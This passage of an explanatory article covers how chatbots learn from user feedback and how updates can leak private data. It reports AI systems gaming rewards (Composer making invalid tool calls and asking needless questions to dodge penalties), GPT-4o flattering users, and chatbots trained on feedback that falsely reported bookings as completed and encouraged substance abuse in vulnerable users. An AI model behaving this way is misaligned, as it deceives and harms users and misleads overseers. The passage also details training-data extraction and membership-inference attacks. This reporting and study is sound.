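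The inefficiency partly protects the chemist's secret, but Cursor has since looked for ways to learn more from each session. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, it added what it calls targeted textual feedback. In the talk *Recursive Model Improvement*, Cursor engineer Robinson (2026) gives the example of a model that calls a tool incorrectly partway through a long task. The training program corrects that step much as SDPO would, but uses a reminder of which tools exist instead of a user's complaint.

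Robinson also describes a less direct way for users to influence the weights. Cursor sorts users' ratings and comments by the weakness they expose, then builds tests and harder practice tasks for those weaknesses. In one kind of task, a program deletes a feature from a working application and rewards the model for making the tests pass again. With this method, nothing a customer typed needs to enter the training data, though people have to decide which weaknesses matter.

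### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that raises the reward, including behaviour that exploits mistakes in how the developers calculate it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report two cases from live training.

Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success gives a reward of 1 and failure gives −1, and the model has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding at a hard task. Trying the task gives an average reward of −0.6, while an invalid call gives no reward or penalty because the example is discarded. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

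In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never made asking worse than editing. Composer edited less and less until Cursor noticed and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate. Cursor has not published the new formula.

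Both faults let the model escape a penalty by avoiding the task. Tab's reward also allows this, since showing nothing earns zero, but its designers chose the exact point at which showing nothing becomes the better choice.

Cursor argues that live training makes such tricks easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and react badly. This seems partly right, but Cursor found the needless questions by monitoring the edit rate, and a company monitors only what it has thought to measure. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, but with chatbots it often captures only what they want at that moment.

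### Hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues trained a small model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a message. They gave it a million examples from Meta AI, duplicating the rare messages with hearts so that these made up a tenth of the set. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts from real users.

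They then used its predictions as a reward to train three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3 70B, giving that reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three versions were also rewarded for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with a heart weight of 0.1 got 9.7 per cent more hearts than the version with a weight of 0, and the version with 0.3 got 28 per cent more. At one heart per thousand messages, a million prompts produce about a thousand hearts, so 9.7 per cent is roughly a hundred extra, about twice the difference chance would typically produce. The 28 per cent increase is well beyond chance.

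The chatbot's most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight on hearts. People rarely reward even correct refusals, so the predictor gave some of them lower scores. Filtering such cases out of its training data helped only a little.

Users tended to leave hearts in emotional conversations and at friendly goodbyes. When trained too strongly on the reward, the chatbot repeatedly ended its own messages with goodbyes such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

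### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the 27th, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

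The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used stored memories and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings were therefore probably a cause, but nobody outside the company can say how much they contributed. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

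Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because its offline tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. That trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because a model trained to win thumbs-up will do well in a test that counts thumbs-up, just as Meta's predictor matched Meta's hearts. A trial can detect flattery only if it measures something that flattery doesn't improve, such as whether people later regret the advice.

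The users who pressed the feedback button acted in good faith, each preferring one answer at one moment. Because everyone shared the same weights, hundreds of millions of other people received a model fitted to those preferences.

### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Flattery is easy to notice when it reaches every user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) studied what happens when only some users reward bad behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has ordinary safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models, which rated its answers. After each round, they trained the model on the answers with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the new version.

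In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when told about the error, so the chatbot learned to report that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, it advised people who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a drug, and learned to leave out the drawbacks. It also learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

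The researchers tested whether the model would target certain users in therapy-like conversations. Some users' background information suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and these users gave good ratings when it encouraged a harmful wish. The others were independent and rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were in the gullible group, the model learned to recognise them. It encouraged behaviour such as substance abuse in these users and gave everyone else proper advice.

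Training produces this result because the model can condition its answer on whatever is in the prompt. Encouraging the 2 per cent raises the reward from them, and the model loses no reward by treating the other 98 per cent well. The operator would see little sign of this. If approval within the small group rose from 40 to 90 per cent, overall approval would rise by one point, which would look like a modest success.

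Safeguards helped less than expected. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though in some settings the chatbot then learned subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

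The main objection is that the users were simulated. The background notes stated the vulnerable users' traits fairly plainly, which real people rarely do. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, but their argument only requires that some small fraction of real users reward harmful answers, which seems hard to deny after the GPT-4o episode. A chatbot with months of notes on a person may also have better clues to that person's vulnerabilities than these models did. A separate danger is that some real users would rate answers dishonestly.

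### Learning selectively from what users write

A rating reduces a whole reaction to one number. What people write contains more, but much of it shouldn't change the model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, propose sorting it first. Suppose a user asked for a short explanation of a scientific idea and replies that one fact is wrong, the answer is too long, an analogy from the kitchen would help, and could the chatbot also write a poem? Their system, SLIFT, has a frozen model split the message into parts and put each into one of three classes:

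- **Fix:** something every good answer to the original request must satisfy, such as the correct fact and the length limit.
- **Spec:** an optional refinement that suits this case, such as the analogy.
- **Null:** anything that gives no reliable lesson about the original request, such as the poem.

SLIFT trains one adapter, which sets the default behaviour, on the Fix parts. The training uses a version of SDPO that works on stored conversations and penalises drift from the original model. A second adapter reads each draft answer and either approves it or writes a short note on what to improve, which the first adapter uses to revise the draft once. SLIFT makes no changes based on the Null parts.

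On a test with simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while plain SDPO reached 49.6. Training the second adapter to leave good answers alone mattered a great deal. Without examples of approval, the other model tested, Ministral3-14B, fell from 69.7 to 57.6 per cent on following precise instructions, well below its starting score.

The gains from real conversations were smaller. After training on 15,000 of them, Ministral's answers beat the original chatbot's only about one percentage point more often than before, though its instruction-following improved by nearly four points. Li and colleagues had another model judge whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific and something a model could act on. It rated 97.0 per cent of the simulated feedback fully usable, but only 50.4 per cent of the real feedback. Because real users' feedback is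 less clear, the manipulation that Williams and colleagues saw within a few rounds would probably take longer to appear in a live product.

SLIFT limits how widely a lesson applies, but it doesn't check whether the user is right. The frozen model sorts each part based on the request, without an outside source, so a confident but false correction could be classed as a Fix and become part of the default answer for everyone.

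### Which conversations providers may use

Whether a provider may train on a user's conversations mostly depends on the type of account. Under its 2025 rules, OpenAI could train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, and it excluded business and API customers by default. Anthropic adopted a similar division in August 2025. It asked people with personal accounts whether they would allow training, and said it would keep their chats for up to five years if they agreed. At both companies, rating an answer could send the whole conversation for training, even if the user had opted out. Providers revise these terms often, so customers need to check the current version. Robinson's talk shows that users' sessions guide Cursor's training, but not that every customer's sessions are included.

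Under those 2025 rules, the chemist's conversations would have stayed out of training if she had used her employer's business account. If she had pasted the route into a personal account, its use in training would have depended on a setting she may never have checked.

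## How one user's data reaches others through shared weights

Suppose the chemist had left that setting on, and the provider trained its next update on her conversation about the manufacturing route. Rivals who want the route could ask the model ordinary questions, prompt it with text that might have come before the secret, test a guess about the route, or compare the updated model with the previous version. Comparing versions is the most powerful of these methods, and with continual learning, every update creates a new pair to compare.

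### Where learning ends and memorisation begins

A model that trains on thousands of chemistry conversations should learn chemistry from them, and nobody would call that a leak. Memorisation is the part of the learning that depends on one particular record. To isolate it, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, split a dataset at random into halves and train a separate model on each. For each token of a record, they subtract the log-probability under the model that never saw the record from the log-probability under the model that did:

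$$\log p_{\text{with}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log p_{\text{without}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Both models learn general chemistry, so it cancels out in the comparison. If the model that saw the chemist's message gives her catalyst's name a probability of 60 per cent and the other gives it 2 per cent, the difference in log probability is $\ln 30$, or 3.4 nats.

In one experiment, researchers generated job applications, each with a number that a hidden rule computed from other details in the application, and trained models to fill in the number. When the rule was simple, the models learned it within a few passes over the data and memorised almost none of the numbers. When the rule was too hard to learn, the models could reduce their loss only by tying each number to the applicant's name and ID, and they could then often produce the number from the name and ID alone. Phone numbers, passwords and unpublished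 reaction conditions are like the hard case, because nothing else in the training data predicts them.

### Getting the text by asking

The simplest leak happens without an attacker, when a customer asks an ordinary question and the model's answer includes the chemist's conditions. Such a leak is hard to notice because the person reading the answer has no reason to wonder where it came from.

An attacker who wants a particular secret can supply the words that came before it and let the model continue. This works much better for short secrets than for long documents. In the pilot study for *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025), researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on a public set of instructions and answers, then sent it 10,000 queries. No answer exactly matched the training data. One wrong token changes what the model is likely to write next, so the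 text drifts further from the original. A model that picks the right token 90 per cent of the time will reproduce a 50-token passage in about one attempt out of 200, but a five-token secret in more than half.

### Testing a guess

Membership inference means working out whether a given text was in the training data. The attacker must already have the text, but can still learn a secret this way. For example, if the rivals have narrowed the chemist's catalyst down to three candidates, they can write the same sentence with each one and test which version the model trained on. Membership can also be the secret itself, as when the training data come from patients with one disease.

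The attack in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) looks only at the positions where the model's most likely next token is wrong. If the text was in the training data, fine-tuning will have raised the probability of the correct token even there, so the attacker runs the text once through the fine-tuned model and once through the original and compares those probabilities. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on news articles, this detected 82.6 per cent of the training texts after full fine-tuning, but only 1.5 per cent when the researchers trained a LoRA adapter on the same data. These results come from one small, old model and one dataset, and the 2026 audit described below found that adapters do leak a secret that appears often enough in the training data.

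### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, showed how much more an attacker can learn from two versions of a model than from one. With $M$ for the old version and $M'$ for the new one, they gave a phrase of $n$ tokens a differential score:

$$DS(t_1\dots t_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[M'(t_i\mid t_{<i})-M(t_i\mid t_{<i})\big]$$

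Suppose that after "the coupling step uses", the old version of the model gives "palladium" a probability of 2 per cent and the new one gives it 60 per cent. That token adds 0.58 to the score. A common word that goes from 40 to 41 per cent adds 0.01. An attacker can find high-scoring phrases without knowing what the update contained. A search program starts with single tokens, keeps the highest-scoring ones, extends each with every possible next token, keeps the highest-scoring ones again, and so on.

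The researchers trained a small model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it with 940 messages from a newsgroup on Middle Eastern politics added. They then searched for phrases by comparing the two versions. Given the word "Turkey", the search returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as its second result. The phrase appeared six times in the newsgroup messages and never in the Reddit comments. A search that used only the new version did not return it in the top 10,000 results. Some phrases that scored high in the comparison, such as "West Bank peace talks", appeared nowhere in the added messages but still revealed their subject. For a drug company, the subject of a research project can be as confidential as its results.

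Rare words were the most exposed. A planted five-word phrase made of rare words scored 2.83 out of 5 when it made up one token in a million of the training data. A phrase that mixed common and rare words scored 0.23.

Mixing public comments into the same update did not protect the private text. Even when the number of added comments matched the size of the original training set, the planted phrase's score stayed at about 3.03. Training the model on more public text in a later update lowered the score from 3.27 to 0.26, but an attacker who had saved the model between the two updates could still use that version.

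Recent methods use the same idea to make a model write out what it learned. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) recovers training text word for word by exaggerating the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original while generating text. Methods of this kind replace each token's score with

$$(1+\beta)\,\ell_{\text{new}}-\beta\,\ell_{\text{old}}$$

where $\ell$ is the score before the system turns it into a probability. Suppose the original model scores "nickel" 3 and "palladium" 0, and fine-tuning raises "palladium" to 2. The fine-tuned model still prefers "nickel". With $\beta=1$, "nickel" stays at 3 and "palladium" goes up to 4, so the text continues with the secret that the model would not have produced by itself. *Diff Mining* (2026) collects the tokens whose scores changed most across many contexts and ranks them, which gives a summary of what the training taught. A provider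 could use it to inspect its own updates.

These attacks need the probabilities, or at least the scores, that a model gives to tokens. Many chatbots return only text, which makes it harder to compare versions. But when a company fine-tunes an open-weight model, the earlier version is already public. Providers of commercial models also often let customers keep using older dated versions, so that an update does not break their software.

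### Why repeated updates make this worse

Suppose a club publishes the average salary of its 1,000 members, £40,000. One person joins, and it publishes the new average, £40,020. Neither figure says much about anyone, but together they give the newcomer's salary:

$$1{,}001\times 40{,}020-1{,}000\times 40{,}000=60{,}020$$

Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026), in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, worked this out for a long series of releases. Let each update add $n$ records, and let $\hat\mu_\tau$ be the average of all the data after update $\tau$. Two consecutive releases then reveal the average of that single update:

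$$\bar X_\tau=\tau\hat\mu_\tau-(\tau-1)\hat\mu_{\tau-1}$$

If 50 updates add 100 records each, one person's record makes up one part in 5,000 of the final average. An attacker with every release can recover the average for a single update, where that record makes up one part in 100. Michel's team proved that, for averages, the power of such an attacker's best attack depends on the size of the update and how unusual the record is, not on how many updates come before or after. If the attacker sees only the final release, the signal weakens with each update.

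So a provider can't rely on later customers to dilute an earlier customer's data if attackers have kept the old versions. The result holds exactly only when a record enters in one update and the attacker has the version just before it. Neural networks are also much more complicated than an average, though the researchers found the same advantage in small image classifiers. They did not test language models.

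*How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tests whether an attacker can tell which records were used in an update by comparing the model before and after it. The attack measures the loss on a record under both versions and takes the difference or the ratio. On a simple classifier of clothing images, an attacker with only the new version guessed correctly 52 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. With both versions, the attacker was right 79 per cent of the time when the update contained 10 images and 70 per cent when it contained 320. Unfamiliar data were also easier to detect. As updates shifted from familiar kinds of image to very different ones, accuracy rose from 56 per cent for a slight shift to 69 per cent for a complete one. This is a problem for continual learning, because its purpose is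 to teach a model things it hasn't seen.

More frequent updates each contain less data, so they hide individual users less well. If a provider goes from monthly updates to one every five hours and receives data at the same rate, each update will contain about 1/144 as much. Cursor's updates draw on billions of tokens, which still hides individuals fairly well. A nightly update on a few dozen conversations hides them much less.

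An attacker can also find out when a record entered and left the training data. In *Timing is Everything* (2026), Fu, Hong and Deng describe someone who asks a chatbot about an illness for some months, recovers, and later has those conversations removed. By comparing successive versions of the model, an attacker could work out roughly when the person was ill. To test the attack, the researchers updated Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights over 40 rounds, adding and removing question-and-answer pairs. For each pair, the attack measures how well every version predicts the text. A small neural network uses the resulting curve to mark when the pair entered and left. The attacker trains this network on their own models, for which they know when each pair was added and removed.

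The researchers scored the attacks with F1, which combines the share of an attack's claims that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Reading the whole curve scored 84 to 95 out of 100, compared with 66 to 74 for testing each version alone and 38 to 52 for comparing only neighbouring versions. Each operation affected 1 per cent of the training data, or about 40 pairs in the smaller dataset. The attacker also had the exact text of each pair and access to all the versions, so the conditions favoured the attack.

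An attacker can extract private data from an old version of a model without comparing it to other versions. In federated learning, participants train a shared model on their own data and exchange only weights, so each sees the intermediate versions. Rashid, Dasu and colleagues, in *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering*, found that these versions can leak more than the final model, which has partly forgotten the earlier participants' data. A malicious participant reconstructed up to 63 per cent of other participants' sensitive data after training had ended. Tampering with selected weights during training raised that to 71 per cent.

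### What makes a secret easier to extract

In the newest measurements, models reproduced secrets more often when the fine-tuning data repeated them more. For *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, published on 25 November, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) put email addresses and phone numbers into fine-tuning data between 1 and 50 times. They trained rank-16 adapters, then prompted each model with the text that came before each secret. LLaMA-3.2-1B reproduced 16 per cent of the secrets that appeared five times, 64 per cent of those that appeared ten times and 95 per cent of those that appeared twenty times. The similarly sized Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost none of the secrets that appeared ten times and 62 per cent of those that appeared fifty times. VaultGemma-1B, which Google pretrained with differential privacy, still reproduced 46 per cent of the secrets that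 appeared fifty times, because the privacy guarantee covers only the pretraining data.

Training made three passes over the data, so the model trained thirty times on a secret that appeared ten times in the data. Expanding the chemist's one message into thirty examples would therefore put her secret in the range where these models began to reproduce secrets. Those examples would vary in wording, so the numbers may not apply exactly.

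The effect of repetition also depends on whether the model needs to remember the secret. Researchers at OpenAI tested this in October 2026 in *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned models on inputs paired with replies, and each reply contained a four-digit code. In some runs the input also contained the code, and in others they had blacked it out. They then hid the code and ranked it against all 10,000 possible codes. This gives a measure called exposure, where $r$ is the true code's rank and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of candidates:

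$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|\mathcal{Y}|-\log_2 r$$

A code ranked in the middle has an exposure of 1, and a code ranked first has the maximum, 13.29. GPT-OSS-20B reached that maximum after 16 appearances when the inputs hid the code. When the code was visible, exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances. The model had learned to copy the code from the input, so storing it was unnecessary.

This is partly reassuring for users whose ordinary chats a provider trains on, where the assistant repeats something the user has just typed. But it is a warning about self-distillation, where the student has to answer without the information in the teacher's prompt, much as in the blacked-out runs. Training the model to predict the user's own messages has a similar effect.

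Schwarzschild's team found two more influences that a provider would struggle to control:

- **Timing.** With GPT-OSS-20B and eight appearances, median exposure was 3.68 for codes in the first fifth of training and 13.29 for those in the last fifth. When the size of the training steps shrank over the run, the order reversed, with 8.76 for early codes and 1.32 for late ones.
- **Other people's data.** Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every code appeared four times. When other codes appeared more often, the same codes reached the maximum. How much one customer's data leak can therefore depend on what other customers typed.

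Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that fine-tuned models memorised more with smaller datasets, larger training steps and longer training. Memorisation kept rising until training had run for about ten times as many passes over the data as gave the best predictions on new text. Stopping at that best point removed much of the leakage, but helped least for rare, unpredictable details inside otherwise ordinary text. Among models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, size had no consistent effect once training stopped at the best point, although earlier work had linked larger models to more memorisation. The large gap in memorisation between LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B also suggests that an operator can't estimate the risk from a model's size.

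### Working through an audit

Providers can measure some of this before release by planting canaries, artificial secrets that they know to look for. A simple audit, based on the one by Noor and colleagues, goes like this:

1. **Write the canaries.** Each one is a realistic record that ends in an invented secret, for example a message from a made-up customer followed by a phone number.
2. **Choose the frequencies.** Noor's team used 800 different secrets and put them in the data 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times each, 8,450 examples in all.
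3. **Write unused strings.** The team made 1,000 more secrets in the same way and never trained on them.
4. **Train as usual,** with the canaries mixed into the real data.
5. **Rank each canary.** Hide the secret, give the model the text before it, and compare the probability of the true secret with the probabilities of the unused ones.
6. **Try to extract it.** Give the model the same text, let it write, and check whether the secret appears.

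Suppose an audit ranks each canary against 1,000 unused strings, so that there are 1,001 candidates and the maximum exposure is 9.97. With 100 canaries at each frequency, the (invented) results might be:

| Times in the data | Median rank | Exposure | Extracted | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 1.1 | 0 of 100 | No different from an unused string |
| 5 | 60 | 4.1 | 2 of 100 | Memorised, but rarely reproduced |
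| 20 | 1 | 9.97 | 90 of 100 | Anyone with the right prompt can get it |

After a secret has appeared five times, the model ranks it above 94 per cent of the alternatives. The model rarely writes the secret out, but an attacker with a short list of candidates would gain a lot from this ranking. Even when there are zero extractions out of 100, the true rate could be as high as about 3 per cent by the statistical rule of three, which would be 30,000 people among a million users.

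An audit should report both ranking and extraction, because one doesn't reliably predict the other. Noor's team found that exposure ranked a canary the model had reproduced above one it hadn't 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Another membership test, which compares losses over short windows of text, did so 54 per cent of the time.

The choice of canaries also affects the result. Schwarzschild and colleagues planted codes at several frequencies in one run, and those that appeared only twice stood out. When every code appeared twice, the signal disappeared. Canaries made up about a tenth of Noor's training examples, so they may have raised one another's readings. An audit can give a falsely low reading if its canaries leave the secret visible in the input and the real data do not. Schwarzschild's team recommends testing with the secret visible, hidden and replaced by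 another, and varying the timing and the other canaries. A provider that updates often needs to score its canaries on every pair of consecutive versions, since an attacker can compare those versions too.

### Lee Luda

The best-known case of a chatbot leaking private messages came from South Korea. In December 2020 the company Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger. It attracted about 750,000 users in three weeks. People soon reported hateful remarks about minorities and replies that seemed to contain real names and addresses. The company withdrew the chatbot in January 2021.

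On 28 April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, about $93,000. It found that the company had trained its chatbot on some 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from about 600,000 people. Many of them had uploaded chats with a partner to the company's app Science of Love, which analysed their relationships. Scatter Lab had not removed or encrypted names, phone numbers or addresses. Its privacy policy mentioned developing new services, but the commission did not accept this as consent to training a chatbot on the messages.

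The commission also reported that Lee Luda picked its replies from Scatter Lab's database of about 100 million real messages written by women in their twenties. Private sentences could therefore reach strangers directly from the database, even if the weights had memorised nothing. The case shows what can happen when a company reuses private conversations, but it is weak evidence about leakage through weights.

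### Whether the weights are the main worry

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, a paper with the subtitle "Privacy Is Not Just Memorization", argue that researchers have concentrated on the wrong risk. They surveyed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025. Nearly half were about leaks of training data, while agents that pass on private information accounted for 2 per cent. Yet the breaches they list mostly came from elsewhere:

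- **Logs.** In January 2025, researchers found an open database belonging to the Chinese company DeepSeek, with over a million log entries that included chat histories and secret keys. More than 370,000 Grok conversations became searchable online after users had pressed a share button.
- **Memory features.** A chatbot with notes on its user may bring up a private detail at the wrong moment, for example by reading it aloud in voice mode.
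- **Inference.** Models can work out where somebody took a photograph, or search the web for scattered facts about a person. In one example, ChatGPT found the name of somebody's cat, a common answer to password-recovery questions.

They also think the danger from pretraining data is overrated, particularly for texts that appeared fewer than four times among trillions of tokens. That view fits the low extraction rates for rare secrets in Noor's audit.

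Their argument is convincing for products whose weights stay fixed. A chemist who uses such a product today should worry more about who can read the provider's logs than about memorisation. But they make an exception for fine-tuning and later training, where they call memorisation a real and understudied risk. Those stages use less data, make more passes over it and favour the data seen last, and they often include what users have typed. Continual learning from users would make such training routine. The other risks would remain, because a provider has to store conversations before it can train on them.

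## Limiting what an update can reveal about one person

A provider that wants to learn from the chemist's conversation can clean the text before training, or change the training so that no one person's data moves the weights far. Cleaning the text is easier and usually reduces the model's ability less. Changing the training mathematically guarantees a limit on what the model can reveal about her, but it limits what the model can learn from her just as strictly.

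### Cleaning the text first

Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) compared the main defences on the same data in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*. They generated 5,000 fictional patient records and added 100 canary patients, each taking a drug with an invented name such as Mabsartinib. Some canaries appeared once in the training data and others up to 64 times. The researchers trained rank-16 adapters on two open models. They then gave each model a canary's record up to the drug name and ranked the true name against 6,300 other invented ones. The table shows how often the true name came first.

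| Defence | Qwen3.5-4B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 73% |
| Removing names, addresses and other identifiers | 87% | 68% |
| Leaving about a quarter of the tokens out of the loss | 53% | 37% |
| Paraphrasing by GPT-5.5 | 12% | 4% |
| Rewriting by GPT-5.5 that also replaces rare details | 5% | 1% |
| Differentially private training, ε = 8 | 0% | 0% |

Removing identifiers, often called scrubbing, did almost nothing to protect the drug names, because a drug name doesn't identify anybody, and neither does the name of the chemist's catalyst. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that would defeat even a much better filter. Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced, and Bob asks about custody of her children. A filter that deletes Alice's message must also detect that Bob's question reveals the divorce.

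Removing duplicates should help more. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-4B completed a record with the right drug name 16 per cent of the time if the name had appeared once in training, and 99 per cent if it had appeared 64 times. gpt-oss-20b did so about once in 37,000 attempts after one appearance, and 69 per cent of the time after 64. Zhao's team didn't test deduplication, and they cite research showing that near-copies also cause memorisation. A provider creates such near-copies when it expands one message into thirty paraphrases. Deduplication across customers also throws away evidence. If 25 pump owners separately report that Halden's repairs have moved to Rotterdam, the number of reports is a good reason to believe them.

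Rewriting gave the best balance in this comparison. Told to replace anything rare enough to single out a patient, GPT-5.5 changed Mabsartinib to imatinib, a real cancer drug. Models trained on the rewritten records predicted new patient records almost as well as those trained on the originals. However, the provider has to pass every record through a capable model, and the protection depends on that model. When the small Qwen3.5-4B did the rewriting, the trained model of the same size still ranked the true drug name first for 24 per cent of canaries. Failures are also abrupt. Among the canaries that appeared 16 times, one leaked in 0.5 per cent of attempts, while the next most exposed leaked in about one in a hundred billion.

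The test of ability measured how well a model predicts typical records, which don't depend on rare details. But an operator who wants the model to learn a new fact may need exactly the detail that a careful rewriter replaces. Changing Rotterdam to Antwerp, for example, would protect Halden's plans but teach the model something false.

Differentially private training reduced memorization of the canaries to about the level of a model that had never trained on them, even when each canary appeared 64 times. However, the privately trained models predicted new records worse than most of the others. *DP-SelFT* (2026) reports that private fine-tuning still often leaves language models substantially less capable than ordinary fine-tuning does.

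### The guarantee

Differential privacy compares two training runs that are identical except that one person's data is missing from one of them. Let $D$ and $D'$ be the two datasets, $A$ the training procedure with all its random choices, and $S$ any set of outcomes, such as the models that name the chemist's catalyst when asked. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every $S$,

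$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The privacy budget ε limits how much one person's data can change any probability. At ε = 0.1 the factor $e^\varepsilon$ is 1.11, at ε = 1 it is 2.72, and at ε = 8 it is 2,981. The number δ is a small allowance for cases where the factor fails. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that practitioners usually set δ well below one divided by the number of people, so for a million users it might be one in a billion.

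The same guarantee applies to anything that someone computes from the finished model without going back to the data. It therefore covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas a canary audit measures only the attacks its designers try.

A published ε means little unless the provider says what counts as one contribution. Zhao's ε of 8 covered a single training record. If a provider turned the chemist's message into thirty training lines and protected each at ε = 8, the guarantee for her as a person would be thirty times weaker, at ε = 240. User-level differential privacy instead protects everything one person contributed as a single unit, which Brown and her colleagues describe as the original intention of differential privacy.

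### The private training step

To meet the guarantee at user level, the training program changes how it combines people's data:

1. For each person in the batch, it works out how that person's data alone would change the weights. The result is a list $\Delta$ with one number per weight.
2. It measures the length of the list, $\|\Delta\|$, and shrinks any list longer than a limit $C$ by multiplying it by $\min(1, C/\|\Delta\|)$. This is clipping.
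3. It adds up everyone's clipped lists.
4. It adds random noise to every number in the total, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $zC$, where $z$ is the noise multiplier.
5. It divides by the number of people and changes the weights.

Limiting each person's contribution and adding noise to the total lets training keep what thousands of people have in common while obscuring what only one of them supplied. For its phone keyboard, Google has used settings of 6,500 people, a contribution limit of 5 and a noise multiplier of 7, which give the noise a standard deviation of 35. One person can move the total by at most 5, so the noise in the direction that person pushes is typically seven times larger. If all 6,500 people push the same way as hard as they can, they move the total by 32,500, more than 900 times the noise.

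Clipping and noise also make the model less capable. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of both sample efficiency and final accuracy, so that practitioners either use too much of the privacy budget or accept a mediocre model.

### Why protecting a person means learning less from them

The loss of sample efficiency isn't only a weakness of today's algorithms. It follows from the definition. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the model answers a question correctly when one user's data is missing, and $p_1$ the probability when it is included. Ignoring δ, the guarantee gives

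$$p_1\le e^{\varepsilon}p_0$$

If $p_0$ is 4 per cent, the middle of the range O'Neill measured before training, then at ε = 1 one user who tells the model the fact can raise this to at most 2.72 × 4, or 11 per cent. For one user to raise it to 46 per cent, the accuracy O'Neill's varied examples preserved, ε must be at least $\ln(0.46/0.04)$, or 2.44.

Several users can teach the model more than one user can. Suppose $k$ people supply the fact. Removing their data one person at a time changes the probability by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$ at each step, so removing the whole group's data changes it by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $0.1k$ must be at least 2.44, so at least 25 people must supply the fact.

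The same inequality limits the chance of a leak. A model with no information about someone's four-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. At ε = 8, the guarantee allows that chance to rise to 2,981 in 10,000, or about 30 per cent.

| ε | A fact answered correctly 4% of the time without the user | A four-digit code guessed 0.01% of the time without the user | Fewest users who could raise the fact to 46% |
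|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | At most 4.4% | At most 0.011% | 25 |
| 1 | At most 11% | At most 0.027% | 3 |
| 2.44 | At most 46% | At most 0.11% | 1 |
| 8 | No useful limit | At most 30% | 1 |

Limiting how much an update can reveal about one person therefore also limits how much the model can learn from that person. The limit applies equally to the chemist's route and the new address of a repair workshop, because both are outcomes that one person's data makes more likely. The last column gives the minimum number of people who must supply the fact, but in practice the noise may mean that many more are needed.

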